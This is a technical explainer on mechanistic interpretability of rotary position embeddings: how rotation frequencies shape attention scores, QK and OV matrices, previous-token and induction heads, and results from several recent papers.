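Later results fit this account. The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm are overconfident, and Gurnee and colleagues stop their Jacobian before the last block by default because including it sometimes added noise to the readings. They suggest that this block mostly calibrates the next-token prediction.

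Directions to which the unembedding gives little weight can also affect computation before the final norm. Cancedda studied the 5% of directions that LLaMA 2's unembedding weights least, 256 out of 5,120 in the 13B model, and called signals in them "dark". In that model, an early MLP writes a very long vector at the first position, and this vector lies almost entirely within these directions. The last few layers erase it, so it has little effect on the final norm's divisor.

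Filtering these directions out of the stream after an early layer raised the loss sharply. To find out why, Cancedda swapped the filtered part between texts at the same position instead of deleting it. This scrambled the dark signals everywhere except at the first token, which is the same in every text, and the sharp loss increase disappeared. Filtering only the first token brought the increase back. The dark vector thus mainly serves to turn that token into an attention sink.

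When the dark directions were kept, removing a quarter of all directions after the thirteenth layer raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. A logit lens would rank the dark directions as the least important in the stream, because it measures a direction's effect on the logits and not what attention heads in later layers read from it.

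## How rotary embeddings change the attention score

In GPT-2, a head's attention score for two tokens depends only on their normalised residual stream vectors. With rotary embeddings, the score also depends on the distance between the tokens.

### From two rotations to one offset

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, started from a requirement. The dot product of a query and a key may depend on the two token vectors and on the difference between their positions, but not on either position alone. They solved this first for vectors with two coordinates, which have a length and an angle. If the length stays the same at every position, the requirement can hold only if the angle grows by a fixed amount per token. Position then acts as a rotation:

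$$R(m) = \begin{pmatrix}\cos m\omega & -\sin m\omega\\ \sin m\omega & \cos m\omega\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\omega$ is the rotation frequency in radians per token. Rotating the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ gives

$$\big(R(i)\,q_i\big)^\top \big(R(j)\,k_j\big) = q_i^\top R(i)^\top R(j)\, k_j = q_i^\top R(j-i)\, k_j$$

because transposing a rotation reverses it, and two rotations in a row add their angles. Shifting both tokens by 1,000 positions changes both rotations but not the product.

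Longer queries and keys split into pairs of coordinates, each with its own frequency. For pair $t$, counted from 0,

$$\omega_t = \text{base}^{-2t/d_{\text{head}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top R(j-i)\,k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $R$ now has one 2 × 2 rotation per pair along its diagonal. The normalisation gains fold into $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as before, since the rotation comes after both matrices.

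Su and colleagues set the base to 10,000. Llama 3 uses 500,000, as Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, note. A pair's wavelength, $2\pi/\omega_t$, is the number of tokens it needs for a full turn. For a head of dimension 128, which has 64 pairs, the wavelengths are:

| Pair | Wavelength at base 10,000 (tokens) | Wavelength at base 500,000 (tokens) |
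|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 63 | 167 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,443 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 118,000 |
| 63 | 54,000 | 2.6 million |

In a text of 8,192 tokens, 14 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn at base 10,000, and 29 never do at base 500,000.

### A previous-token head from one pair, then from eight

Suppose that, before any rotation, the key in one pair is ahead of the query by an angle $\delta$. At relative offset $\Delta = i - j$, the pair adds

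$$|q|\,|k|\cos(\omega\Delta - \delta)$$

to the score, before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. This peaks at $\Delta = \delta/\omega$. With $\omega = 1$, $\delta = 1$ and both lengths equal to 1, the peak falls on the previous token, where the rotation has turned the query forward by exactly the angle it was behind.

The peak nearly repeats, though, because over the next six tokens the pair turns another 6 radians, only 0.28 short of a full turn. The token seven back therefore scores almost as high as the previous token. Adding pairs with other frequencies fixes this. The second row below uses the eight fastest pairs of a 128-dimensional head at base 10,000, with frequencies from 1 down to 0.37. In each pair the query is behind the key by that pair's $\omega_t$, and the row gives the average over the eight.

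| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | −0.65 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Eight pairs | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 | −0.26 | −0.56 | −0.55 | −0.36 | −0.18 |

All eight pairs point in similar directions at offset 1, but at offset 7 they point in different directions and mostly cancel. At offset 45 the single pair returns to 0.9998, while the average over the eight pairs is 0.13.

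Queries and keys with larger norms magnify these differences, which sharpens the attention pattern. If the score at offset 1 is 16, the eight-pair head gives the previous token about 30 times the weight of either neighbouring token. With the same top score, the one-pair head gives the previous token only 1.9 times the weight of the token seven positions back.

Barbero and colleagues describe this construction and prove more generally that, for any query and any distance, some key makes the attention weight largest at that distance. For distance $r$, such a key is the query with each pair $t$ rotated forward by $r\omega_t$. The score at offset $\Delta$ is then $\sum_t |q_t|^2\cos(\omega_t(\Delta - r))$, which reaches its maximum at $\Delta = r$.

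This conflicts with the common description that rotary embeddings make attention fade with distance. Su and colleagues derived an upper bound on the score that tends to fall as the distance grows, and gave this as a reason for their choice of frequencies, but the score itself need not fall with the bound. Barbero and colleagues found the decay when every coordinate of the query and key was 1, which aligned the two at the start. With independent random coordinates, the average score was zero at every distance. A query and key that start out unaligned can score higher at a greater distance, as in the table, where both rows rise from offset 0 to offset 1.

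### Position multiplies the content match

Writing out the rotation separates two parts for each frequency:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_t \Big[\cos(\omega_t\Delta)\, C_t + \sin(\omega_t\Delta)\, S_t\Big]$$

$$C_t = q_{t,1}k_{t,1} + q_{t,2}k_{t,2}, \qquad S_t = q_{t,1}k_{t,2} - q_{t,2}k_{t,1}$$

$C_t$ is the ordinary dot product within the pair. $S_t$ is largest when the key is a quarter turn ahead of the query, and it contributes nothing at offset 0. Both depend on the contents of the two tokens.

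With rotary embeddings, the attention score has no term that depends only on position, as GPT-2's position–position term does. In the one-pair example, doubling the key's length also doubles the gap between the scores at offsets 1 and 2, from 0.46 to 0.92. If the key is zero in every pair, the score is zero at every distance.

Content can also change the distance at which a head's attention score is highest. Suppose one word's key is 1 radian ahead of the query in the fastest pair, and another word's key is 3 radians ahead. That pair then adds most to the first word's score when the word is one token back, and most to the second word's score when it is three tokens back. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) cites a 2025 variant called PoPE that removes this dependence by making the angle independent of content.

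Other relative schemes keep content and position separate. T5, an earlier Google model, adds a learned number to the score for each range of offsets, so one fixed QK matrix still describes the content match. Rotary embeddings lose that separation, but they gave better results in EleutherAI's 2021 blog post *Rotary Embeddings*. Models of about 125 million parameters reached a validation loss of 2.759 with rotary embeddings, 2.801 with T5's scheme and 2.809 with learned position vectors. The order was the same at about 1.4 billion parameters.

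### One QK matrix per offset

Replacing $q_i$ with $W_Q x_i$ and $k_j$ with $W_K x_j$ gives a QK matrix that depends on the offset:

$$W_{QK}(\Delta) = W_Q^\top R(-\Delta)\, W_K = \sum_t \Big[\cos(\omega_t\Delta)\, Q_t^\top K_t + \sin(\omega_t\Delta)\, Q_t^\top J K_t\Big], \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

where $Q_t$ and $K_t$ are the two rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that produce pair $t$. A context of 8,192 tokens has 8,192 such matrices per head, but in a 128-dimensional head they are all weighted sums of the same 128 fixed matrices, each of rank at most 2.

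The plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the matrix for offset 0, where a token attends to itself. For the one-pair previous-token head, it gives a score of 0.54, which does not show that the head prefers the previous token. The product is more misleading when the query is 3 radians behind the key. The head then prefers the token three positions back, but the product gives −0.99, which looks like strong avoidance.

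The plain matrix is a good approximation when a head relies on slow pairs and the tokens are close together. At base 500,000, the slower half of the pairs turn by at most 0.14 radians over 100 tokens, so each pair's contribution changes by at most about 14% of $|q_t|\,|k_t|$. For the fast pairs, the approximation is poor even at an offset of 1.

In the first layer of a Llama-style model, the matrices $W_{QK}(\Delta)$ completely describe the attention scores. The residual stream contains no position vectors, so an analyst can compute $e_i^\top W_{QK}(\Delta)\,e_j$ for the normalised embeddings of any two words at any offset $\Delta$. In a previous-token head, most pairs of words score higher at offset 1 than at other offsets.

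A wrong sign gives wrong scores without causing an error. Using $R(\Delta)$ instead of $R(-\Delta)$ changes the example to $\cos(\Delta + 1)$, so the score at offset 1 is −0.42 instead of 1. Papers also differ in how they write the rotation, so the safest check is to compare a few computed scores with the model's own at offsets other than 0.

The frequencies must also be the ones the model uses. Developers often rescale them to extend a model's context, and García-Castellanos and colleagues describe several methods. Positional Interpolation divides every frequency by the same factor. With a factor of 4, the pair tuned to the previous token would peak four tokens back. YaRN avoids this by leaving high frequencies unchanged and dividing only low frequencies by the full factor, with a gradual transition in between.

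### Weight analyses that need an offset

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to study heads that match tokens. Mostly positive eigenvalues of a QK product suggest that a head attends to tokens resembling the current one. With rotary embeddings, these eigenvalues depend on the offset. For example, if the residual stream has two coordinates, the key matrix leaves them unchanged, and the query matrix turns them back by 1 radian, then the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}(\Delta)$ are $\cos(\Delta-1) \pm i\sin(\Delta-1)$, where $i$ is the imaginary unit. At offset 1 both equal 1, which is perfect matching. At offset 4 their real part is −0.99, so the same head avoids tokens resembling the current one.

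Singular vectors, which pair up the query-side and key-side directions that produce the largest scores, change too. So do the singular values, which measure how large those scores can get. If both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ double the first of two coordinates and keep the second, then

$$W_{QK}(0) = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}(\text{quarter turn}) = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ -2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

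At offset 0, this head has one strong direction and one weak one, with singular values 4 and 1. After a quarter turn, both singular values are 2, so the two directions are equally strong.

The rotation only mixes coordinates inside the head, after $W_Q$ and $W_K$ project the residual stream. If each matrix has linearly independent rows, neither the query-side nor the key-side subspace that the head reads changes with the offset. An analyst can therefore use $W_Q$ and $W_K$ without the rotation to check whether a head can read a given direction at all.

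Composition scores measure how strongly a later head can read an earlier head's output. For the key side, the usual score is the size of $W_{QK}W_{OV}$ divided by the product of the two matrices' sizes, where $W_{QK}$ comes from the later head and $W_{OV}$ from the earlier one. With rotation, the query-side and key-side scores depend on an offset. An induction head has no single correct offset, because the earlier occurrence of the token may be 20 or 2,000 tokens back. One option is to compute the score over a range of offsets. Another is to multiply, for each pair, the size of $Q_t$ by the size of $K_t W_{OV}$. This product doesn't depend on the offset and is an upper bound on the size of the pair's part of $W_{QK}(\Delta)W_{OV}$. The value-side score uses only OV matrices, so it needs no offset.

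Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much a head's QK matrix changes with offset. He subtracts the plain QK matrix from the matrix at offset $\Delta$, divides the squared size of the difference by the squared size of the plain matrix, and averages this ratio over offsets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The average, $\rho$, is 0 for a head whose matrix doesn't change with offset.

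To see what drives $\rho$, suppose the query rows are orthonormal and so are the key rows. Pair $t$ then contributes in proportion to $2 - 2\cos(\omega_t\Delta)$. At offset 2, this factor is 2.8 for the fastest pair but only 0.000004 for a pair that turns 0.001 radians per token. A low $\rho$ therefore mostly shows that a head's weights lie in slow pairs.

An induction head has to find a match at any distance, so it should have a low $\rho$. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, Bento found that $\rho$ had rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74 with a measure of induction behaviour. The ten strongest induction heads were among the lowest 7% of heads by $\rho$ in TinyLlama-1.1B but only among the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B, so $\rho$ can narrow a search for induction heads but doesn't identify them. Bento notes that $\rho$ also includes changes to the scores that the softmax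 cancels.

### What remains of the free choice of basis

In GPT-2, the coordinates of a head's queries and keys are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ with $M^{-\top}W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $MW_K$ leaves the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ unchanged. (Biases have to change in the same way.) Because of this freedom, TransformerLens can optionally use the singular value decomposition of the QK matrix to build new query and key weights with orthogonal directions, which may be easier to interpret.

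With rotary embeddings, the same replacement gives

$$W_Q^\top M^{-1} R(-\Delta)\, M\, W_K$$

For the scores to stay the same at every offset, $M^{-1}R(-\Delta)M$ must equal $R(-\Delta)$, provided again that neither weight matrix has redundant rows. $M$ therefore has to commute with the rotation, which restricts it in two steps:

1. $M$ can't mix different pairs. Each pair turns at its own speed, so content moved from one pair to another would turn at the wrong speed.
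2. Within a pair, $M$ must commute with a rotation of the plane. Every 2 × 2 matrix that does so has the form $\begin{pmatrix}a & -b\\ b & a\end{pmatrix}$, which is a rotation combined with a positive scale.

Bento derives the same result. In each pair, one can rotate the query and key weights by the same angle, multiply the key weights by a positive number and divide the query weights by it without changing the attention score. For a 128-dimensional head, rotary embeddings reduce the number of free parameters in this transformation from 16,384 to 128. Llama 3 8B has even fewer per head because four heads share one key matrix and must all use the same rotation and scale.

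The coordinate pairs are therefore meaningful units, although the two axes inside each pair are arbitrary. An analyst can compare $|q_t|\,|k_t|$ across pairs, or measure the angle between query and key within one pair, because no permitted change of basis affects these quantities. The angle of the query alone is not meaningful in this way, since it depends on the choice of axes.

TransformerLens's option for rewriting the weights mixes the pairs, so it would change a rotary model's attention. The January 2025 code stops with the message "You can't refactor the QK circuit when using rotary embeddings". This check is at the start of a function that also rewrites the value and output weights, so it blocks that step too. An analyst can still rewrite those weights separately, and doing so is exact in a rotary model.

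### Query and key biases

Qwen2.5, unlike Llama, adds biases to its queries and keys. With $q_i = W_Qx_i + b_Q$ and $k_j = W_Kx_j + b_K$, the score before scaling has four terms:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}(\Delta)\,x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top R(-\Delta)\,b_K + b_Q^\top R(-\Delta)\,W_K x_j + b_Q^\top R(-\Delta)\,b_K$$

| Term | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| content–content | fixed match between two tokens | match that changes with the offset |
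| content–key bias | same for every source, so the softmax cancels it | preference for certain distances, set by the current token |
| query bias–content | preference for certain source tokens | preference for certain source tokens that changes with the offset |
| query bias–key bias | constant, so the softmax cancels it | preference for certain distances, whatever the tokens |

In GPT-2, the key bias has no effect on the attention pattern, so an analyst can set it to zero. Doing this in a rotary model would change the pattern. The term that combines the query and key biases depends only on relative position, so biases are an easy way to build a previous-token head. Suppose both biases have length 8 in the fastest pair of a 128-dimensional head, with the query bias 1 radian behind the key bias. After division by $\sqrt{128}$, they add $5.7\cos(\Delta - 1)$ to the score of the token $\Delta$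 positions back. If nothing else differs, the previous token gets about 13 times the weight of the token two back.

A rotary model can have such a term even if its attention layers have no biases. GPT-J combines rotary embeddings with LayerNorm, and folding the LayerNorm bias into $W_Q$ and $W_K$ creates query and key biases. (GPT-J rotates only some of each head's coordinates, and the rest follow the GPT-2 rules.) In a Llama-style model, which has neither kind of bias, a component that all normalised stream vectors share can have the same effect. Without such a component, a head's scores cannot favour a distance regardless of the tokens. Bento's ratio leaves biases out, and he tested it only on models that have none.

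### Two ways to store the pairs

The formulas leave open which coordinates of a query form a pair, and model code uses two conventions. Su and colleagues pair neighbouring coordinates (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). Other code splits the vector in half and pairs each coordinate with the one at the same position in the other half. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the halves as the "real" and "imaginary" parts, as if each pair were one complex number. EleutherAI's post includes code for both conventions, taken from two EleutherAI projects.

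| In a 128-dimensional head | Neighbouring pairs | Split halves |
|---|---|---|
| Partner of coordinate 0 | 1 | 64 |
| Partner of coordinate 1 | 0 | 65 |
| Coordinates that turn fastest | 0 and 1 | 0 and 64 |
| Coordinates that turn slowest | 126 and 127 | 63 and 127 |

Reordering the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in the same way converts one convention into the other without changing any score. Meta's original Llama code uses neighbouring pairs, and the Hugging Face version reorders the rows for split halves. The same row of a head's $W_Q$ or $W_K$ can therefore have a different number in the two versions.

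Applying the wrong pairing convention gives the wrong scores at every offset except 0. For example, suppose a head stores four coordinates as split halves, with frequencies 1 and 0.01. If the key is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the query is (0.54, 0, −0.84, 0), which is 1 radian behind the key, the correct score is 0.54 at offset 0 and 1 at offset 1. Code that assumes neighbouring pairs also gives 0.54 at offset 0, but it gives 0.29 at offset 1. A test on the plain QK matrix would miss this mistake because it only checks offset 0.

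### The OV matrix and rotated values

Rotary embeddings do not change the value vectors, so the distance between two tokens affects a head's output only through the attention weight $A_{ij}$. Eigenvalue tests for copying, value-side composition scores and maps from source tokens to logits therefore use the OV matrix as they do in GPT-2.

García-Castellanos and colleagues changed this on purpose. Their method, RoVE, rotates each value by its own position and then reverses the rotation for the query's position after averaging:

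$$\text{output}_i = W_O\, R(i)^{-1}\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, R(j)\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O\, R(j-i)\, W_V\, x_j$$

The head now also has a separate OV matrix for each offset, so what it writes can reverse sign with distance. A head that copies a feature through the fastest-rotating pair at offset 0 writes −0.99 times that feature at offset 3, plus a small component in the pair's other direction. An eigenvalue test on the plain OV matrix would still classify this head as copying at every distance.

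In a GPT-2-style model with 354 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, rotating the values raised a combined score for few-shot tasks from 0.166 to 0.186 and lowered perplexity at the training length from 15.64 to 15.52. In a 124-million-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens, the few-shot score rose less, from 0.138 to 0.142. At four times the training length, rotating the values lowered the larger model's perplexity from 840 to 311, but the model is unusable at that length either way unless the frequencies are rescaled.

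These are small experimental models, but García-Castellanos and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation for a different reason. Its keys and values share one compressed representation, so rotating the keys also rotates the values. The model then reverses the rotation at the output so that only the relative position remains. An analyst studying what a head in such a model copies has to choose an offset for the OV matrix too. Direct logit attribution still works without an offset because it starts from the head's actual output.

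## How attention heads use the rotation frequencies

Training determines how much each coordinate pair contributes to a head's score. When the query and key have large components in a fast-rotating pair, the score is sensitive to a shift of one token. In a slow pair, even a shift of a thousand tokens may change the score only slightly. Rotation alone doesn't guarantee that scores decay with distance, although such decay is the usual explanation for why rotary embeddings help. Barbero and colleagues therefore examined how trained models use the fast and slow pairs.

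### Where trained models put their longest queries and keys

Barbero and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 7B, which uses a base of 10,000 and has 128 pairs in each 256-dimensional head. A pair's contribution to the score can't exceed $|q_t|\,|k_t|$, so a pair with short queries and keys contributes little. They averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations and the 16 heads of each layer. The slowest pairs had the longest queries and keys in every layer, while fast pairs had notably long ones mainly in the first and last layers. Queries for Italian, Chinese, Python code and long additions showed nearly the same pattern. The value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate, didn't show it, so the rotation is the likely cause.

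Llama 3.1 8B, with a base of 500,000, also has its longest queries and keys in slow pairs. They begin around pair 40 of 64, which turns by about 0.0003 radians per token. In Gemma 7B they begin at about 0.0006, a similar speed even though the two models' bases differ by a factor of 50. A larger base gives a model more pairs at these speeds. In a 128-dimensional head, 27 of 64 pairs turn by less than 0.0006 radians per token at base 500,000, compared with 12 at base 10,000.

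The lengths of the query and key vectors in a pair of dimensions only limit how much that pair can contribute to the attention score. If a slowly rotating pair adds nearly the same amount to every source token's score, it has almost no effect on the attention weights after the softmax, however long the vectors are. Barbero and colleagues also note that queries and keys are short but not zero at the middle frequencies, so those frequencies may still contribute.

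### Positional heads in the fast pairs

Two heads in Gemma 7B's first layer use the fast pairs much more than the others. Head 5 attends to the current token, and head 8 to the previous one. To see how closely they follow the construction from the previous section, Barbero and colleagues compared their scores with the highest score that the lengths of the query and key would allow. Some of the values, rounded:

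| Head | Query position | Highest possible score | Score of current token | Score of previous token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (current token) | 3 | 484 | 383 | 82 |
| 5 (current token) | 7 | 122 | 91 | 55 |
| 8 (previous token) | 2 | 79 | 5 | 35 |
| 8 (previous token) | 7 | 57 | 3 | 14 |

At positions 2 to 7, head 5 reaches 70% to 81% of the limit, so its queries and keys are closely aligned, as the construction requires. Head 8 reaches only 18% to 45%, which is weaker evidence for the construction, since it would align the query with the rotated key in every pair. Head 8 still works reliably, because a gap of 10.6 at position 7 gives the previous token about 40,000 times the weight of the current one.

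Without rotation, a first-layer head in a Llama-style model couldn't attend this way. In a text made up of a start marker and the same word twice, both copies of the word have the same embedding and therefore the same key, so they get equal weight, and neither can get more than half of the attention. This argument applies to a single head that reads only token embeddings, but several layers together can recover some position information from the causal mask, which hides later tokens.

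Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, give a general test for positional heads. When two source tokens swap places, the score at each position stays the same in a purely positional head, while in a purely symbolic head each score moves with its token. They prove that a head can behave in both ways on the same text only if it gives all earlier tokens the same score.

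The researchers applied the test to models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families. Each prompt listed 256 people with their favourite colours and then asked about one of them. They swapped blocks of the list and compared the average attention to each block before and after. Symbolic heads relied on slow pairs, and positional heads on moderately fast ones. Heads that relied on the fastest pairs tended to score high on both measures, which means their attention was nearly uniform.

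This last result seems to conflict with Gemma 7B's heads, which build positional patterns from the very fastest pairs. The measurement may explain the difference. The fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens, so its contribution largely averages out over a longer block, which would make a preference for one exact offset hard to see. In a separate experiment, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-head models with a restricted range of frequencies. These models failed at a positional task when they had only slow pairs, and did worse at a symbolic task when they had only fast ones.

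### A slow pair that works for 8,000 tokens

Another head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the beginning of the text. Barbero and colleagues traced the default attention to the marker to one slowly rotating pair of dimensions, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. For ordinary tokens, the query in this pair is always close to (−4.1, 11.3) and the key is close to (11.2, −3.5). The marker's key is (−2.5, 1.3).

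Before rotation, the query's dot product is about −85 with an ordinary token's key and 25 with the marker's key. After division by $\sqrt{256} = 16$, the marker's score is 6.9 higher, which gives it about 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token if nothing else differs. An apostrophe just before the current token, which the head detects with its fast pairs, overrides this default because its total score is about 7, against about 2 for the marker.

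With the vectors held fixed, the rotation changes the two dot products as follows:

| Distance in tokens | Ordinary token | Beginning marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −85 | 25 |
| 4,000 | −140 | 34 |
| 8,000 | −106 | 21 |
| 12,000 | −4 | −5 |
| 16,000 | 101 | −28 |

The signs stay correct over Gemma 7B's whole context of 8,192 tokens. At 16,000 tokens the mechanism would fail, because the pair would give higher scores to distant ordinary tokens than to the marker.

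Barbero and colleagues prove a general version of this for a head with one pair. In a long enough text, the pair rotates to almost any angle, so no such head can keep nearly all its attention on a chosen token regardless of the token's position. The proof doesn't cover real heads, which have many pairs, although the long query and key components are often in just one or a few slow pairs. The result also suggests why Llama 3 needed a larger base. At base 10,000, even its slowest pair would complete about two turns in a context of 128,000 tokens.

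Researchers have used the same division between pairs to speed up attention. Retrieval heads find related tokens far back in a text, and *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses only their slow pairs to choose which tokens to attend to. *FASA* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a few pairs reproduce how a head selects tokens by content, while most of the others add fixed patterns such as attention to recent tokens. An analyst can test this hypothesis on a single head by summing the scores over a few pairs and checking how much of the attention pattern remains.

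### Leaving the slowest pairs unrotated

If slow pairs mainly carry content, a model should perform as well without rotating them. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction $p$ of the pairs. At $p = 0.75$, a 256-dimensional head has 32 unrotated pairs. Even with rotation, 28 of these wouldn't complete a turn within 8,192 tokens at base 10,000.

They trained Gemma 2B models from scratch for 10,000 steps at that context length, separately on English Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. Lower perplexity is better:

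| Rotation | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All pairs, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All pairs, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest 75% (p-RoPE) | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest 25% (p-RoPE) | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Only some coordinates, as in GPT-J | 4.454 | 6.456 |

Leaving out the slowest quarter improved perplexity slightly on Wikipedia (by 0.021) and negligibly on FlanV2 (by 0.0007), but the results don't show how much perplexity varies between training runs. Removing the fastest quarter instead also helped slightly on Wikipedia, so the Wikipedia results alone are weak evidence about which end of the range matters. Barbero and colleagues expect the main benefit in longer contexts, which they lacked the resources to test.

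*AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later used p-RoPE as a baseline in four models with 430 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Training loss was slightly lower than with full rotation in all four, by 0.006 to 0.012. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was higher than with full rotation in two models and lower in two. These independent runs support the claim that models can do without the slowest rotations, but provide little evidence that removing them makes a model more capable.

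An unrotated pair's part of the QK matrix is the same at every offset, so an analyst can study it exactly as in GPT-2.

### The same circuit under three position schemes

Every model that forms induction heads in the usual way needs a previous-token head, whatever its position scheme. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, compared these heads in seven models using the eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ of the plain QK matrix, the one for offset 0:

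$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\text{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}$$

$D$ is 0 if all eigenvalues are real. This is the case for a symmetric matrix, which gives the pair "cat, dog" the same score in either order. $D$ approaches 1 if the matrix acts mostly like a quarter turn. For the two-coordinate head whose query matrix turns back by 1 radian, the eigenvalues at offset 0 are $0.54 \pm 0.84i$, so $D$ is 0.84.

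Li ranked all heads in each model by $D$. The last column gives the median position of the five strongest previous-token heads in that ranking, where 0 is the lowest $D$ in the model and 1 is the highest.

| Model | Position scheme | Median rank of top five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned vectors | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned vectors | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | distance penalty | 0.26 |
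| Pythia-410M | rotary, a quarter of coordinates | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | rotary, a quarter of coordinates | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | rotary, all coordinates | 0.79 |

BLOOM uses ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. Its QK matrices therefore don't have to represent position, and its previous-token heads look like those in the models with learned position vectors. Pythia combines rotary embeddings with LayerNorm and still has the rotational pattern, so RMSNorm can't be the cause.

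Li calls the low-$D$ heads content-like because a model with learned position vectors can find the previous token by matching similar vectors, much as it would match similar words. In the sinusoid example for GPT-2, the QK matrix had to rotate the position vectors by one token's step, but this can still give a low $D$ if the vectors change slowly, since the step is then small. A step of 0.1 radians gives a $D$ of only 0.10.

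A low $D$ also doesn't mean the matrix is symmetric. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1 & 4\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ is far from symmetric, yet both its eigenvalues are 1. In GPT-2 small, removing the antisymmetric part of the main previous-token head's QK matrix raised the loss on repeated random text by about 50%. That head therefore relies on the order of the two tokens despite its low $D$.

Calling a head "rotational" also requires a comparison with chance. Random matrices with the same singular values as GPT-2's have an average $D$ of about 0.61. Previous-token heads in the rotary models stay near this value, while the median over all heads falls to between 0.40 and 0.45. So previous-token heads stand out because training reduced rotation in most other heads.

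In saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-160M, all heads start at the random level. Between training steps 512 and 1,000, the average attention to the previous token jumps from 0.37 to 0.95 in the head that becomes the previous-token head. The rotational share of its weights rises into the top tenth of the model at the same time, and the median $D$ falls only afterwards. Before the jump, the weights don't predict which head this will be.

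### Deleting the sine part

Li also deleted, one head at a time, the sine terms of the score, which change sign when the offset does. In the one-pair previous-token head, this deletion changes $\cos(\Delta - 1)$ to $0.54\cos\Delta$. The values at offsets 0, 1 and 2 are then 0.54, 0.29 and −0.22, so the head attends to the current token instead.

Li repeated the deletion for every head in the three rotary models and measured the loss on repeated random text, where low loss requires induction. The most damaging deletion in each model was:

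| Model | Head | Rank as a previous-token head | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | layer 5, head 2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | layer 1, head 11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | layer 14, head 26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

This is the strongest evidence in the preprint because it comes from changing the models and because the most affected head was one that the theory predicts. Llama 3 8B's top-ranked previous-token head is in layer 0, which Li considers too early to supply the induction heads. Between 92% and 99% of heads, including other strong previous-token heads, changed the loss by less than 0.01. Those previous-token heads may have backups, which testing one head at a time can't detect.

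To test whether a model could learn induction without the sine terms, Li then trained two-layer attention-only models on sequences that each followed their own random rule for the next token. A penalty during training drove either the sine terms or the antisymmetric part of the plain QK matrix to almost zero. Each condition had five runs.

| Model and penalty | Training steps until induction formed |
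|---|---|
| Learned positions, no penalty | 600 |
| Learned positions, symmetric QK matrix | 1,740 |
| Rotary, no penalty | 940 |
| Rotary, no sine terms | about 1.4 times as many |
| Rotary, symmetric QK matrix | about 1.7 times as many |

All the models eventually learned the task. The rotary models without sine terms still formed heads that attended most to the previous token, using cosines alone. They could do this because cosines of different frequencies can partly cancel at offset 0. For example, $\cos(0.5\Delta) - 0.3\cos\Delta$ equals 0.70, 0.72 and 0.67 at offsets 0, 1 and 2. The peak at offset 1 is so shallow that the head needs queries and keys with much larger norms to sharpen it.

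So none of these mechanisms is strictly necessary, at least in very small models, even though deleting one from a trained model can be very damaging. The rotary models with a symmetric plain matrix also show that looking at the plain matrix alone can be misleading. Their previous-token heads behaved like those in the unconstrained models, because the direction came entirely from the sine terms, which the plain matrix doesn't contain.

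The comparison between designs covers only seven models, of which one uses a distance penalty and one rotates every coordinate. With three rotary models and four others, randomly assigned labels would separate the groups perfectly with probability 1 in 35, so this test could not have produced a $p$-value below 0.029. Li names Qwen and Mistral as the obvious models to add.

### Induction heads and the ratio ρ

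Induction heads are the other half of this circuit. As noted in the previous section, they tend to have a low value of Bento's ratio $\rho$, which measures how much a head's QK matrix changes with offset. The rank correlation between $\rho$ and induction scores was strongest in the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M (−0.74), and weakest in SmolLM2-1.7B (−0.55).

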